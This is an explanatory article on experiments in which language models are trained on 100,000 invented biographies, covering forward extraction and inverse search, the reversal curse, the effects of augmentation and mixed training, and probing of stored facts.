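# Finding a person from stored facts: what language models trained on synthetic biographies can and cannot retrieve

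## The synthetic biographies and the two kinds of question

Large language models learn facts from the text they train on and store them in their parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers test what a model can do with a stored fact by asking it questions, and the direction of the question matters. In forward extraction, they give the model a name and ask for a fact, as in "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" In inverse search, they give it facts and ask for the name, as in "Who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, New Jersey?" Anya is an invented person, and anyone with her biography in front of them could answer both questions.

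In 2023 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Meta and Yuanzhi Li of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI trained language models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, including Anya. The models could learn to answer forward questions about people they had seen no questions about, but they scored near zero on inverse search unless the training text put facts before the name. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) introduces the biographies and tests forward extraction. Part 3.2 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tests inverse search and other uses of stored facts.

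### How the models learn

A language model reads text as a row of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. With the tokenizer of GPT-2, the OpenAI model whose design most of these experiments borrow, "October" is one token and so is "1996", while names and most other facts take a varying number. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, using only the tokens before it, and training shifts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. This is next-token prediction. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $L$ tokens is then a product,

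$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^{<i}),$$

where $x^{<i}$ stands for everything before position $i$.

Every factor in that product predicts later text from earlier text. A sentence with Anya's name followed by her birth date therefore trains the model to produce the date from the name, but not the name from the date. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the same point more generally, saying that training on a sentence of the form "A is B" directly reinforces the step from A to B but not the step from B to A. A network could still, in principle, store the pair in a form that works in both directions, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

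Language models are usually trained in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, which for commercial models covers a large share of the internet. In their standard runs, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models from random parameters using only biographies. They then fine-tuned the models, a shorter stage, on questions paired with answers. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. For most of their tests, they instead used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains a small correction added to them, because it gave higher accuracy. In separate runs, they skipped fine-tuning and trained models from scratch on biographies and questions together, which they call mixed training.

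### One hundred thousand invented people

The main dataset is called bioS. Allen-Zhu and Li drew each person's first, middle and last name from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000 English names, redrawing so that no two people share a full name. They then drew five facts about each person independently, with every value equally likely, and added a sixth determined by the person's employer.

| Fact | Anya's value | Possible values | Sentence templates |
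|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | October 2, 1996 | 67,200 (200 years × 12 months × 28 days) | 46 |
| Birth city | Princeton, NJ | 200 | 49 |
| University | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 300 | 49 |
| Major | Communications | 100 | 52 |
| Employer | Meta Platforms | 263 | 47 |
| Company city | Menlo Park, CA | follows from the employer | 48 |

The company city is the only one of the six facts that depends on another, because it is where the employer has its headquarters. Everybody at Meta, for example, works in Menlo Park. A model that knew nothing about anyone could still score 13.7% on this fact by always guessing New York. The other five are independent of each other, so knowing Anya's university doesn't help predict her major or her birthday. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the dataset for experiments at Google DeepMind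 and list this independence among its main advantages. When a model can't infer one fact from another, a right answer has to come from recall.

The sizes of the lists also affect whether an inverse question has only one right answer. With 100,000 people spread over 67,200 dates, about one and a half people share each birthday on average, so a question that gives only the date often has more than one right answer. Adding the birth city makes 13.4 million combinations, and fewer than one person in a hundred shares both date and city with anyone else. The five independent facts together allow roughly 10^14 profiles. A full description therefore almost certainly fits only one person, and a model's failure to find that person can't be blamed on an ambiguous question.

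To turn a profile into text, the researchers picked a random template for each fact and filled it in. Anya's entry opens with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and continues down the table, one sentence per fact. Other templates are more florid (one man "has his annual celebration" on November 12, 2088), and together they allow about 13 billion wordings of a single biography. In the basic version, each person gets one biography, always in the table's order, with the full name in the first sentence and a pronoun in every later one. The average biography is 73 tokens long, and the whole dataset is a little over seven million tokens. Nobody checked the profiles for plausibility. Birth years range from 1900 to 2099, and a person born in 1900 may be listed as working at Meta.

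In all of these biographies, the name comes before every fact. Other versions give a person several differently worded entries, shuffle the sentences or repeat the full name. These changes are called knowledge augmentation, and forward extraction depends heavily on them. None of them puts a fact before the first mention of the name, so for inverse search Allen-Zhu and Li had to build extra versions that do.

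Template prose is not much like real prose, so the researchers made a second dataset, bioR, from the same 100,000 people. They gave each profile to the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model, asked for a biography of about 50 words, and tried again whenever the result left out one of the six facts. Llama also added invented details. It gave Nicole Kevin Pratt, whose profile has her working for Procter & Gamble in Cincinnati, a vice-presidency, a husband and three children, and it gave Hunter Bennett Kenny, born in 2033, an internship with Senator Chuck Schumer. These entries are about as long as the template ones, 72 tokens on average, and typically open with the full name as well, but the facts come in varying order. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore relied on bioS for their negative results, because showing that a model cannot search backwards requires controlling what comes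 first in the text.

### The models and the held-out people

The default model for bioS is a 12-layer GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and for bioR it is a wider version with 302 million. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a 682-million-parameter model, but only to check that one negative result was not caused by the network being too small. They replaced GPT-2's original encoding of word positions with a newer one, and repeated the question tests with Llama-style networks of the same sizes. These models are tiny by current standards, but 124 million parameters is more than a thousand for each invented person, and pretraining went through bioS about 540 times. By the end, the models predicted the tokens that carry the six facts with well over 99% accuracy.

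The model has stored the facts, at least in the sense that it can continue a biography it has already seen. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish memorisation from knowledge. Memorisation is reproducing an exact sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of France", while knowledge is information abstracted from its original wording, so that it remains available when the wording changes. High accuracy on the training text is not enough to determine which one a model has, because either would produce it.

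Each person has six questions, one per fact, and the model has to write out the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li count an answer as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly, so "Princeton" without "NJ" is wrong, and so is a synonym. I don't expect this strictness to matter much, because the answers come from short fixed lists and training contains tens of thousands of examples of the expected format.

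The training text includes everyone's biography, but the model is trained on questions and answers about only 50,000 people. The headline accuracies all come from the other 50,000, the held-out people. If Anya's questions had been in training, the model could have memorised the question about her birth city and its answer without using her biography. For a held-out person, the biography is the model's only source for the answer. Training on questions about the other people gives the model ample practice with the format, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain a failure. Accuracy on the two halves can differ widely, as it did for models trained on only one version of each biography.

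For inverse search, Allen-Zhu and Li kept this split and reversed the questions. A low score might then partly reflect the novelty of the answer as well as the direction of the question, because full names are unique and a held-out person's full name was never an answer in training. In the forward test, a held-out person's birth city had already been the right answer for about 250 people in the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li also asked for the first name alone, which largely removes this problem because there are only 400 first names, and each belongs to about 125 people whose questions were in training.

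### Why models trained on the internet cannot settle it

Questioning GPT-4 would have been far less work, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what it was trained on. If it correctly answers "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?", it may have extracted the city from a biography, or its training data may have included a quiz page with the same question and answer. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that filtering the training data for that question would not be enough, because the data could still contain a near-equivalent about where Lincoln grew up, a version in French, or one in broken English.

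Failures are just as hard to interpret. A model may get a question wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it saw too few questions of that type to learn what they require. For inverse search, it is also unknown how often the training text mentioned the facts before the name.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities and got a correct parent 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 child-parent pairs this produced and asked for the child, given the parent. GPT-4 named the child for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. The gap is larger than the two percentages suggest, because GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly in every one of those pairs. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions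 from this test tentative because they did not know the training data. They also considered that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. That explanation is less likely because Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same gap, but it is still unclear what the models had read.

Using invented people removes these unknowns but makes the data less realistic. No real collection of text describes everyone equally often, in six tidy sentences, hundreds of times. Allen-Zhu and Li call the weaknesses inherent to language models, but their controlled experiments establish this only for models trained in this way. Applying the conclusion to models like GPT-4 is an inference that needs separate evidence.

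Other researchers have adapted the design. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses lists of the same sizes but only five templates per fact. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) reduces the population to 10,000, replaces the cities and companies with made-up ones, and adds a blood type. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) gives 1,000 people biographies that contradict each other, to study how a model handles the conflict.

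### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues, whose paper came out in September 2023, a few days before those of Allen-Zhu and Li, also used invented facts in their main experiment, but they started with models already pretrained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts appeared only with the name first and thirty only with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. On the description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the name 96.7% of the time when given the description, and the description 0.1% of the time when given the name. On the name-first facts, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. When given the description of a name-first fact, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random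 one. Training on thirty more facts in both orders, to teach the model that such statements can be reversed, made no difference. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse, meaning that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A" from it. The same kind of model can reverse "A is B" when the statement is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in retrieving from the parameters.

The two projects cover each other's gaps fairly well. Fine-tuning adds facts to a network that has already been trained, and facts learned in pretraining might behave differently. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch and also trained them on inverse questions, with answers, for half the population. Berglund and colleagues used a model that had been trained on real text and was about 1,400 times the size of the default GPT-2.

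Later work has avoided the failure, in every case by changing the training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reached 50% on reversal tasks with a special data recipe, compared with near zero with forward facts alone. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that hide words and have the model restore them. They found that reversal succeeds only if the model is explicitly trained to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Ordinary next-token prediction trains the model to predict the person's name in this way when the name comes at the end of the biography.

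## Varied biographies make stored facts extractable

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model pretrained on one biography per person cannot answer most questions about people like Anya Forger, while a model pretrained on five varied biographies per person answers nearly all of them. The first model does poorly even though forward extraction should be the easy direction, since Anya's name comes before every fact in her biography. By the end of pretraining, it has been trained about 540 times to produce "Princeton" somewhere after "Anya Briar Forger".

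### One fixed biography per person

Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on the basic version of bioS, which has one fixed-order biography per person, and then fully fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people. The model answered questions about that half almost perfectly. It answered only 9.7% of questions about the remaining people correctly, even though it could predict their biographies almost perfectly too.

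The researchers tried many fine-tuning settings, because poor ones could also produce a result that low. They ran full fine-tuning with three learning rates and two strengths of weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing large. They also ran LoRA with corrections of many sizes to both the attention layers and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input). The 9.7% is the result with LoRA at good settings. Forgetting doesn't explain the result either, because LoRA leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged and did only slightly better than full fine-tuning. The result was still poor with a larger network and longer pretraining.

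The average hides one exception. The model answered 33% of the birth-date questions, which leaves an average of about 5% for the other five facts. Birth date is also the fact that always comes first, and the training objective suggests why this matters. Write $n$ for Anya's name and $a_1, \dots, a_6$ for her facts in their fixed order, and ignore the template words between them. Pretraining then raises the product

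$$p(a_1 \mid n)\; p(a_2 \mid n, a_1)\; p(a_3 \mid n, a_1, a_2) \cdots p(a_6 \mid n, a_1, \dots, a_5).$$

A question gives only the name, so answering it requires $p(a_k \mid n)$. Only the first factor has that form. When the model predicts Anya's birth city in pretraining, her birth date is already in the text, and that date alone narrows 100,000 people down to one or two. When it predicts her university, the date and city together identify almost anyone. The model can therefore learn to predict later facts from "October 2, 1996" and "Princeton, NJ" without using the name, and the loss is just as low. The question doesn't include the date or city, so a model that relies on them has nothing to predict from.

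This explains why birth date does better than the rest, but not why it stops at 33%. A likely reason is that, with a single biography, Anya's birth date appears only after the phrase "was born on", so the model may have linked the date to the combination of her name and that phrase. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar inside the network, where the birth date could be easier to read after such a phrase than straight after the name.

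### Rewording, shuffling and repeating the name

The researchers then changed the biographies but kept the facts and the fine-tuning questions the same. They used three kinds of augmentation, separately and in combination.

Rewording gives Anya several biographies that use different templates but all begin with her birth date. In one she "was born on" October 2, 1996, and "spent her early years in" Princeton. In another she "came into this world on" that date and "originated from" Princeton.

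Shuffling changes the order of the sentences. One version may start with Anya Briar Forger's early years in Princeton, then give her major, and not mention her birth date until the fifth sentence. Whichever sentence comes first uses her full name, and the rest use pronouns.

Repeating the name means replacing every "she" with "Anya Briar Forger", so each sentence contains the full name. Each new fact still comes after the earlier ones, but it is now much closer to the name.

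| Biographies per person | Wording | Order of facts | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one version | fixed | 9.7% |
| 1 | one version | shuffled once | 4.4% |
| 5 | reworded each time | fixed | 41% |
| 5 | same six sentences | shuffled each time | 70% |
| 5 | reworded each time | shuffled each time | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li kept the number of training steps the same, so extra training can't explain the improvement. With five biographies of Anya, the model trains on her facts as often as before, but on each biography only a fifth as often.

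Accuracy drops to 4.4% because one shuffle per person still gives Anya a single biography in a single random order, so the model can again rely on whatever facts happen to come before the one it has to predict. The fixed order at least put everyone's birth date straight after the name, whereas after one shuffle any given fact has that position for only a sixth of the population. The Llama-written biographies in bioR vary a great deal in wording and order from person to person, but with one biography each, accuracy on held-out people was 10.0%. Variety across the population is evidently not enough, and the model has to be trained on more than one description of the same person.

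With five shuffles, the facts that precede Anya's employer change from one biography to the next, but her name always comes before it. Predicting the employer from the name is then the only method that works in every version. Each fact also has about a 60% chance, $1 - (5/6)^5$, of directly following the name at least once. Directly following the name can't be strictly necessary for extraction, though, because the chance is the same when the researchers also reword the biographies, and accuracy is then 96.6%.

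Repeating the full name also raised accuracy. Llama-style networks gave similar results to GPT-2. Zucchet and colleagues ran their own test with different templates and a different measure of knowledge. They varied the number of training templates per fact from 1 to 16, with and without shuffling, and found that random order was crucial and some variety in wording was necessary. They interpret Allen-Zhu and Li's results to mean that repeating the name helps mainly when the order is fixed and the texts are not very diverse.

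### Reading the facts inside the network

The explanation so far, that the model ties a fact either to the name or to the preceding facts, is a guess based on the model's right and wrong answers. Allen-Zhu and Li tested it with two kinds of probe, neither of which requires the model to answer questions. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes at each token, to see what information they hold.

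The position-based probe tests how early in a biography the network holds each fact, such as Anya's employer. The researchers run the biography through the pretrained model and take the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at six places, one just before each fact. In Anya's biography, the first place is after "was born on" and the fifth is just before "Meta Platforms". At each place, they train a linear classifier to predict the employer from these numbers. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can do little processing of its own. The pretrained model stays frozen, apart from a very small trainable correction to the embeddings. Testing all six facts at all six places takes 36 such classifiers.

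In the main results, the classifier predicts only the first token of each fact, which for the birth date is the month. The researchers did not try to predict the whole date because there are more possible dates than people in the half they trained the classifiers on.

With one fixed biography per person, the probe predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy from the earlier places, but with 99.5% accuracy just before the employer's name. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, accuracy was close to 100% for all six facts at the first place, before the text had stated any of them. Accuracy was somewhat lower when the probe had to predict the whole of a long fact, such as a university. Rewording or shuffling alone made the facts readable earlier than in the basic version, which fits the intermediate accuracies in the table.

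The low early readings suggest that the model was using the preceding facts, but they don't quite prove it. A model could also produce them by using the name to retrieve the employer only once the sentence about the employer begins. This explanation is hard to believe, because such a model should also be able to answer a question that gives Anya's name and asks for her employer, and the models fail on such questions even after fine-tuning.

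Allen-Zhu and Li tested the dependence on preceding facts more directly with another dataset. They grouped the six sentences into three pairs, with birth date always before birth city, university before major, and employer before company city. They then shuffled the pairs and varied the wording. This let them compare how well the probe predicted the birth city, for example, before and after the text gave the birth date. In the main test, with two biographies per person, accuracy depended strongly on whether the paired fact had already appeared. With five biographies per person, it still depended on this, but less strongly.

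For employer and company city, the model may have learned only where each company is based. No such rule connects birth dates with birth cities, so to predict Princeton better after seeing October 2, 1996, the model must have memorised something about the people born on that date. It had linked one of Anya's facts to another, which doesn't help when the question contains only her name.

In the query-based probe, the researchers give the frozen model only Anya's full name, between a start token and an end token, without her biography. They train a linear classifier on the last layer's activations at the end token to predict each of her six facts, again with a small correction to the embeddings. If the classifier succeeds, the facts are available from the name alone.

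Across the differently augmented datasets, this probe's accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned models' accuracy on questions. Fine-tuning could teach the model to answer questions about a fact if the probe could predict that fact from the name, but mostly failed otherwise. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that pretraining determines whether a fact will be extractable, because it determines whether the model stores the fact on the name.

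The researchers also tested whether the probes were too weak to find the facts, which might be stored in a form that a linear classifier can't read. Larger corrections to the embeddings made no important difference. For the position-based probe, they also allowed a small trainable correction inside the body of the network, but accuracy did not rise significantly. Fine-tuning can change the network much more than a probe can, and it could not recover the facts either. The methods people use to adapt models therefore did not find the facts, though a more elaborate method might.

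### What rewording does, and whether repetition is to blame

Rewording the biographies while keeping their facts in a fixed order raised accuracy from 9.7% to 41%, even though, unlike shuffling, it doesn't break the link between a fact and the ones before it. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, offer a mathematical reason why wording should matter by itself. They analysed how a simplified network with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer changes through pretraining and fine-tuning.

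Each of Xu and Chen's pretraining sentences contains a subject, a phrase such as "was born in" or "hails from", and an answer. The network learns to produce the answer from the subject and the phrase together. A question contains the subject and a question format instead of such a phrase. Xu and Chen proved that fine-tuning can make the question format work as a substitute for the phrases if the fine-tuning facts cover enough of them. If the network learned somebody's birthplace only through "hails from", and no fine-tuning fact has linked the question format to "hails from", the network may store the birthplace in its parameters but fail to produce it when asked.

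Let $R$ be the number of phrases in circulation, $K$ the number of phrases pretraining used for each well-covered fact, and $m$ the number of facts in fine-tuning. Under their conditions, the error on facts left out of fine-tuning is at most

$$R \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{m K^2}{2R^2}\right).$$

Each fine-tuning fact connects the question format to roughly $K$ phrases at once, which is why $K$ has such a large effect. With 50 phrases and 5,000 fine-tuning facts, the bound exceeds 100% at $K = 1$, so it guarantees nothing, but it is practically zero at $K = 5$. Xu and Chen proved that a substantial share of the errors may remain if $mK/R$ is too small. They also pretrained a full GPT-2 on movies and their directors, taken from PopQA, a set of questions about real people, places and works. Accuracy on movies left out of fine-tuning rose with both the number of phrasings and the number of fine-tuning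 examples.

The theory fits the direction of Allen-Zhu and Li's result better than its size. With their roughly 50 templates per fact and 50,000 people in fine-tuning, the bound on the error is about 0.2% even at $K = 1$, but the real model got about 90% of its answers wrong. One difference is that Xu and Chen's sentences contain one fact each, so their network has no earlier facts to rely on. This can't explain the whole gap, because the error on birth dates, which no other fact precedes, was still 67%. Their proof also assumes that the vectors for all the names are at right angles, which is impossible for 100,000 names in 768 dimensions.

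Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that heavy repetition of one text is not in itself harmful. They made models already pretrained on ordinary text memorise invented facts, each written only as a name, a meaningless token and an answer. There were 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author. After 20 passes, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered ordinary questions about the facts with 36% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 of the facts in each relation, using a single question wording, and accuracy on the remaining facts rose to 76%.

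Fine-tuning worked better when the model had memorised the facts more thoroughly. For the facts about authors, accuracy on new question wordings was 35% with three passes over the bare facts before fine-tuning and 98% with twenty. So a model can memorise a fact in a single wording and still extract it later. This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, because only the name and the meaningless token come before the answer, so the model has no earlier facts to use instead. But Wu and colleagues' models had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text, which could also explain the result, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

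### People with five biographies help people with one

Allen-Zhu and Li asked whether varied text about some people would make facts about others extractable, since some people have thousands of web pages about them and others have one. They created a second population of 100,000 invented people, the celebrities, who shared no names with the first population and had five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original 100,000 people, the minority, kept one shuffled biography each. The researchers pretrained a model on both groups, fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only, and tested it on the minority.

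Adding the celebrities raised accuracy on the minority from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% for the Llama-written biographies in bioR. The minority's texts were unchanged, and only one in six pretraining entries was now about them. Fine-tuning on questions about half of the minority instead made a negligible difference, so the gain came from pretraining. Both probes support this, as the minority's facts had become easier to read from their names.

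The celebrities' biographies force the model to retrieve facts using the name, and it seems to use the same method for people whose biographies don't require it. Xu and Chen's theorem gives a related result for facts that pretraining stated in only one way. Fine-tuning on well-covered facts makes these extractable too, because both sets of facts share phrases. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, though, the change was already visible before fine-tuning.

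The benefit was smaller when the two groups' texts had different formats. It shrank when the minority's facts came in a fixed order and the celebrities' did not, and when the minority's biographies repeated the full name and the celebrities' used pronouns. When both groups in bioR repeated the full name, accuracy on the minority reached 82.2%.

General text did not help with extraction at all. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with WikiBook, 16 gigabytes of English Wikipedia and books, which made up half of the pretraining sequences. The model's English improved, but it still struggled to extract facts about the minority. This is a little surprising, because Wikipedia is full of biographies, and it limits how far the celebrity effect can be generalized. Allen-Zhu and Li believe the effect strongly suggests that the same thing happens in real training data. It may well happen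 where obscure and famous people appear in similar kinds of text, such as short encyclopedia entries. The experiment gives less reason to expect it for a fact that appears once, in an unusual document.

They recommend rewriting text of that kind several times before pretraining. A small model can do this, since it only has to paraphrase the text it is given. Even shuffling sentences or translating them into French helped.

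### How often each person appears, and how fast the model learns

Zucchet and colleagues used a version of the dataset in which every biography is varied, so the model does learn to recall the facts from a person's name. They measured how long this takes and whether it happens faster when some people appear more often than others.

Their default model has 44 million parameters and trains on 64,000 people for 16,000 steps, reading about each person about 32 times. The biographies never repeat, because each one has freshly chosen templates and a random order, with the full name in every sentence. There are 25 templates per fact, and the researchers set aside five of them for each person for testing. They measure how accurately the model fills in the facts in sentences it has never seen about that person, which avoids the fine-tuning that asking questions would require at every stage of training.

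The model learned in three phases. It quickly picked up the overall statistics, such as which cities exist and how common they are. It then plateaued, doing no better than a model with no information about individuals. It began to connect people with their own facts only after the plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people as that number was varied from 4,000 to 256,000.

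They attribute the plateau to attention, the part of the network that determines how much each position draws on earlier ones. To learn that Anya works at Meta, the network has to trace its error in predicting "Meta" back to her name. Until attention concentrates on the name, the error signal also spreads over irrelevant words, which slows learning.

To test this, they trained one model, saved its attention patterns at various stages, and then trained a second model from scratch with those patterns in place of its own. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. With patterns from early in training, after 500 or 1,000 steps, it learned more slowly than with untrained ones. At that stage the first model was attending mainly to the words that indicate the type of fact, which are enough for guessing a plausible city but not for finding Anya's. Because the experiment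 changed the attention patterns directly, it is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and accuracy would be.

If the plateau is the time the model needs to develop this attention, making a small group of people appear more often should shorten it. Zucchet and colleagues made the $i$-th person appear with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ everyone is equally common, and larger values concentrate the data on fewer people. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. At 0.7, the most common 1% of 64,000 people would account for a little under a quarter of all biographies. Above 0.8 the plateau grew longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the few people it saw most.

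Once the attention is in place, an equal distribution is better, because with an uneven one the model learns rare people slowly, and they are most of the population. If the distribution must stay fixed throughout training, the best choice becomes more uneven as the population grows or the training run gets shorter, because the plateau then takes up more of the run.

Changing the distribution during training avoids much of the compromise. Zucchet and colleagues used a warm-up, training first on a subset of the people and later on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the model reached 94.92% accuracy. Training only on a smaller group covered fewer facts overall. A model trained on 83,000 people reached 97.72% accuracy on them, which amounts to 63.26% of the full population's facts.

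Zucchet and colleagues consider their results a partial explanation of the celebrity effect. People who appear often help the model develop the attention patterns it needs, and the same patterns then work for everyone else. In their own experiments, however, this mostly speeds up learning. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the minority had one biography each, shown repeatedly, and without the celebrities their facts remained almost impossible to extract even after long training. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this repetition may have made the effect larger.

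They also tested whether later training can add what pretraining missed. When they fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the original population collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this. Fine-tuning worked better for people who were rare in the original data. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest, the model reached about 50% accuracy on the other 120,000. Fine-tuning on more biographies of those 120,000 raised this to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse.

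## Mixing questions into pretraining

A model that learns one fixed biography per person, and only later trains on questions, correctly answers 9.7% of the questions about held-out people. Allen-Zhu and Li raised this to 86.6% by training on the same biographies and questions together from the start. On the Llama-written biographies of bioR, this mixed training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 77.7%.

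The training text contains everyone's biography, but it has questions and answers about only half of the people, and Anya Forger is not in that half. The model reads the text in sequences of 512 tokens. Each sequence covers people picked at random and contains either only biographies or only questions and answers. A question is therefore never in the same sequence as the person's biography, so the model has to answer from its parameters.

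In the standard runs, 80% of the training tokens came from questions. Training was no longer than ordinary pretraining, so the model went through the biographies about 108 times instead of 540. It still learned to predict the facts in them with well over 99% accuracy. A larger share of questions made the model more accurate on held-out people, even though it spent less of its training on their biographies and more on questions about other people. The gain was larger when the biographies were not varied.

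Varying the biographies raised the two-stage method to 96.6% but made little difference to mixed training, which already seems to fix the same problem.

### The order in which the model learns

Allen-Zhu and Li tracked how accurately the model predicted the first token of each fact during training. They measured accuracy separately for biographies and questions, and for people with training questions and held-out people. Everyone's biography was in the training text, so if the questions had no effect on how the model learned biographies, it should have learned both groups' biographies at the same speed.

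Accuracy rose quickly, first on the training questions and then on the biographies of the same people. The model took longer to learn the biographies of the held-out people, and it began to answer questions about them only after that.

The model may learn the questions first because training on any of them directly raises $p(a_k \mid n)$, the probability of a fact given the name alone, whereas training on a fixed-order biography does this only for the birth date. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the model learns facts about the first group from the questions, then connects those people's biographies to the stored facts, and finally applies the same connection to everyone else.

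The curves show the order of these steps but don't prove that each one causes the next. The evidence that the share of question data affects accuracy is stronger, because the researchers varied that share and accuracy on held-out people changed with it.

This resembles the celebrity effect, in which varied biographies of some people made facts about others extractable. A person with training questions appears in seven texts instead of one, and six of them pair the name directly with a single fact. Anya has only her biography, but the model has learned from the others to store facts with names.

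The same questions help little after pretraining, probably because the model has already found another way to predict the biographies. Hardly any error is left to push it towards a different method. The fine-tuning data also contains no text about the held-out people, so nothing in it directly trains the model to store their facts differently.

### Studying to pass the test

Allen-Zhu and Li call this learning order abnormal. They compare it to how some students "study to pass the test", starting with past exam questions and looking up the answers in the textbook. People more often read the textbook first, and model developers have usually kept most question data for the end of training. For this reason, Allen-Zhu and Li treated the two-stage method as the more demanding test.

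The 86.6% figure is for held-out people, so the objection doesn't mean that it comes from memorised answers. Whether a model learns in the same order as a person also matters little for retrieval.

The comparison with exams does point to a limit of the experiment. Each kind of fact has one question wording, and the test uses the same six wordings as the training questions, with different names. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could answer a question about a kind of fact that no training question covered. If the training questions had never asked about employers, the model might have learned Anya's employer from her birth date and city, as the two-stage model seems to.

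The amount of question data is also unrealistically large. Allen-Zhu and Li note that Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, supplied only 2% of the tokens used to train Llama. They still recommend adding more question data to pretraining, and their results support this if the questions resemble those users will ask.

### Why mixing works

Ying Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the network. They took Llama-3.2, Pythia and Qwen-3 models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, already pretrained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned them on one fixed-order biography for each of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of those people. The two-stage models learned the biographies and then the questions, while the mixed models learned both in one shuffled stage. Mixing raised accuracy on held-out people by more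 than 38 percentage points.

Both versions could complete the biographies with at least 88.7% accuracy and answer the training questions with at least 98.1% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixed training makes the stored facts retrievable from a question as well as from a biography, but doesn't store more facts. That conclusion depends on what counts as storing a fact, because a model that completes a biography from the preceding facts may not have linked each fact to the name.

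To test the idea, they compared the network's activations in a late layer, just before it turns what it has retrieved into an answer. They took one set from just before a fact in the biography and the other from the end of the question about that fact. If the activations are similar, the steps that complete the biography should also answer the question.

The researchers measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations, counting only the directions that matter for predicting the fact. The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A threshold on this measure separated most right answers from most wrong ones. For people's jobs, 76% of cases were above the threshold in the mixed Llama and 20% in the two-stage one. Some of this separation comes from the method, because the researchers chose the directions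 partly to make the differences between biography and question vary more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Another of their tests doesn't rely on that choice. They trained a linear classifier to read the first token of a fact from the activations at the end of a question, using people with training questions. They then applied it, unchanged, to both the biographies and the questions of held-out people, and calculated

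$$\frac{\text{accuracy from biographies} - \text{accuracy from questions}}{\text{accuracy from biographies}}.$$

This is roughly the share of readable facts that the model loses when it gets a question instead of a biography. For example, if the classifier read 80% of facts from biographies and 20% from questions, the share would be three quarters. The two-stage models lost most of the facts, while the mixed models lost only a small part. Zhang and colleagues call this causal evidence because the classifier stays the same and only the activations differ. The comparison locates the failure in the activations, but the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed. The biography also contains the person's earlier facts, which the question leaves out, so it gives a two-stage model more information.

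To find out how training produces the similarity, they then calculated two gradients for each fact, one for the biography and one for the question. Each gradient is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the right answer more probable. In the mixed Llama, the similarity between the two gradients stayed at about 0.8 to 1.0 throughout training for the facts the model ended up recalling. In the two-stage Llama, the gradients diverged while the model learned the biographies. They moved closer once training on the questions began, but their similarity stayed below 0.7.

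Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what each method minimises. Mixed training minimises the error on biographies and questions together, which favours a solution that works for both. In two-stage training, the model learns a solution for biographies before it is trained on questions. The explanation is plausible, but the gradients are not independent evidence for it. A gradient depends on the activations where it is calculated, so similar activations tend to produce similar gradients, and it is hard to tell from the measurements which similarity came first.

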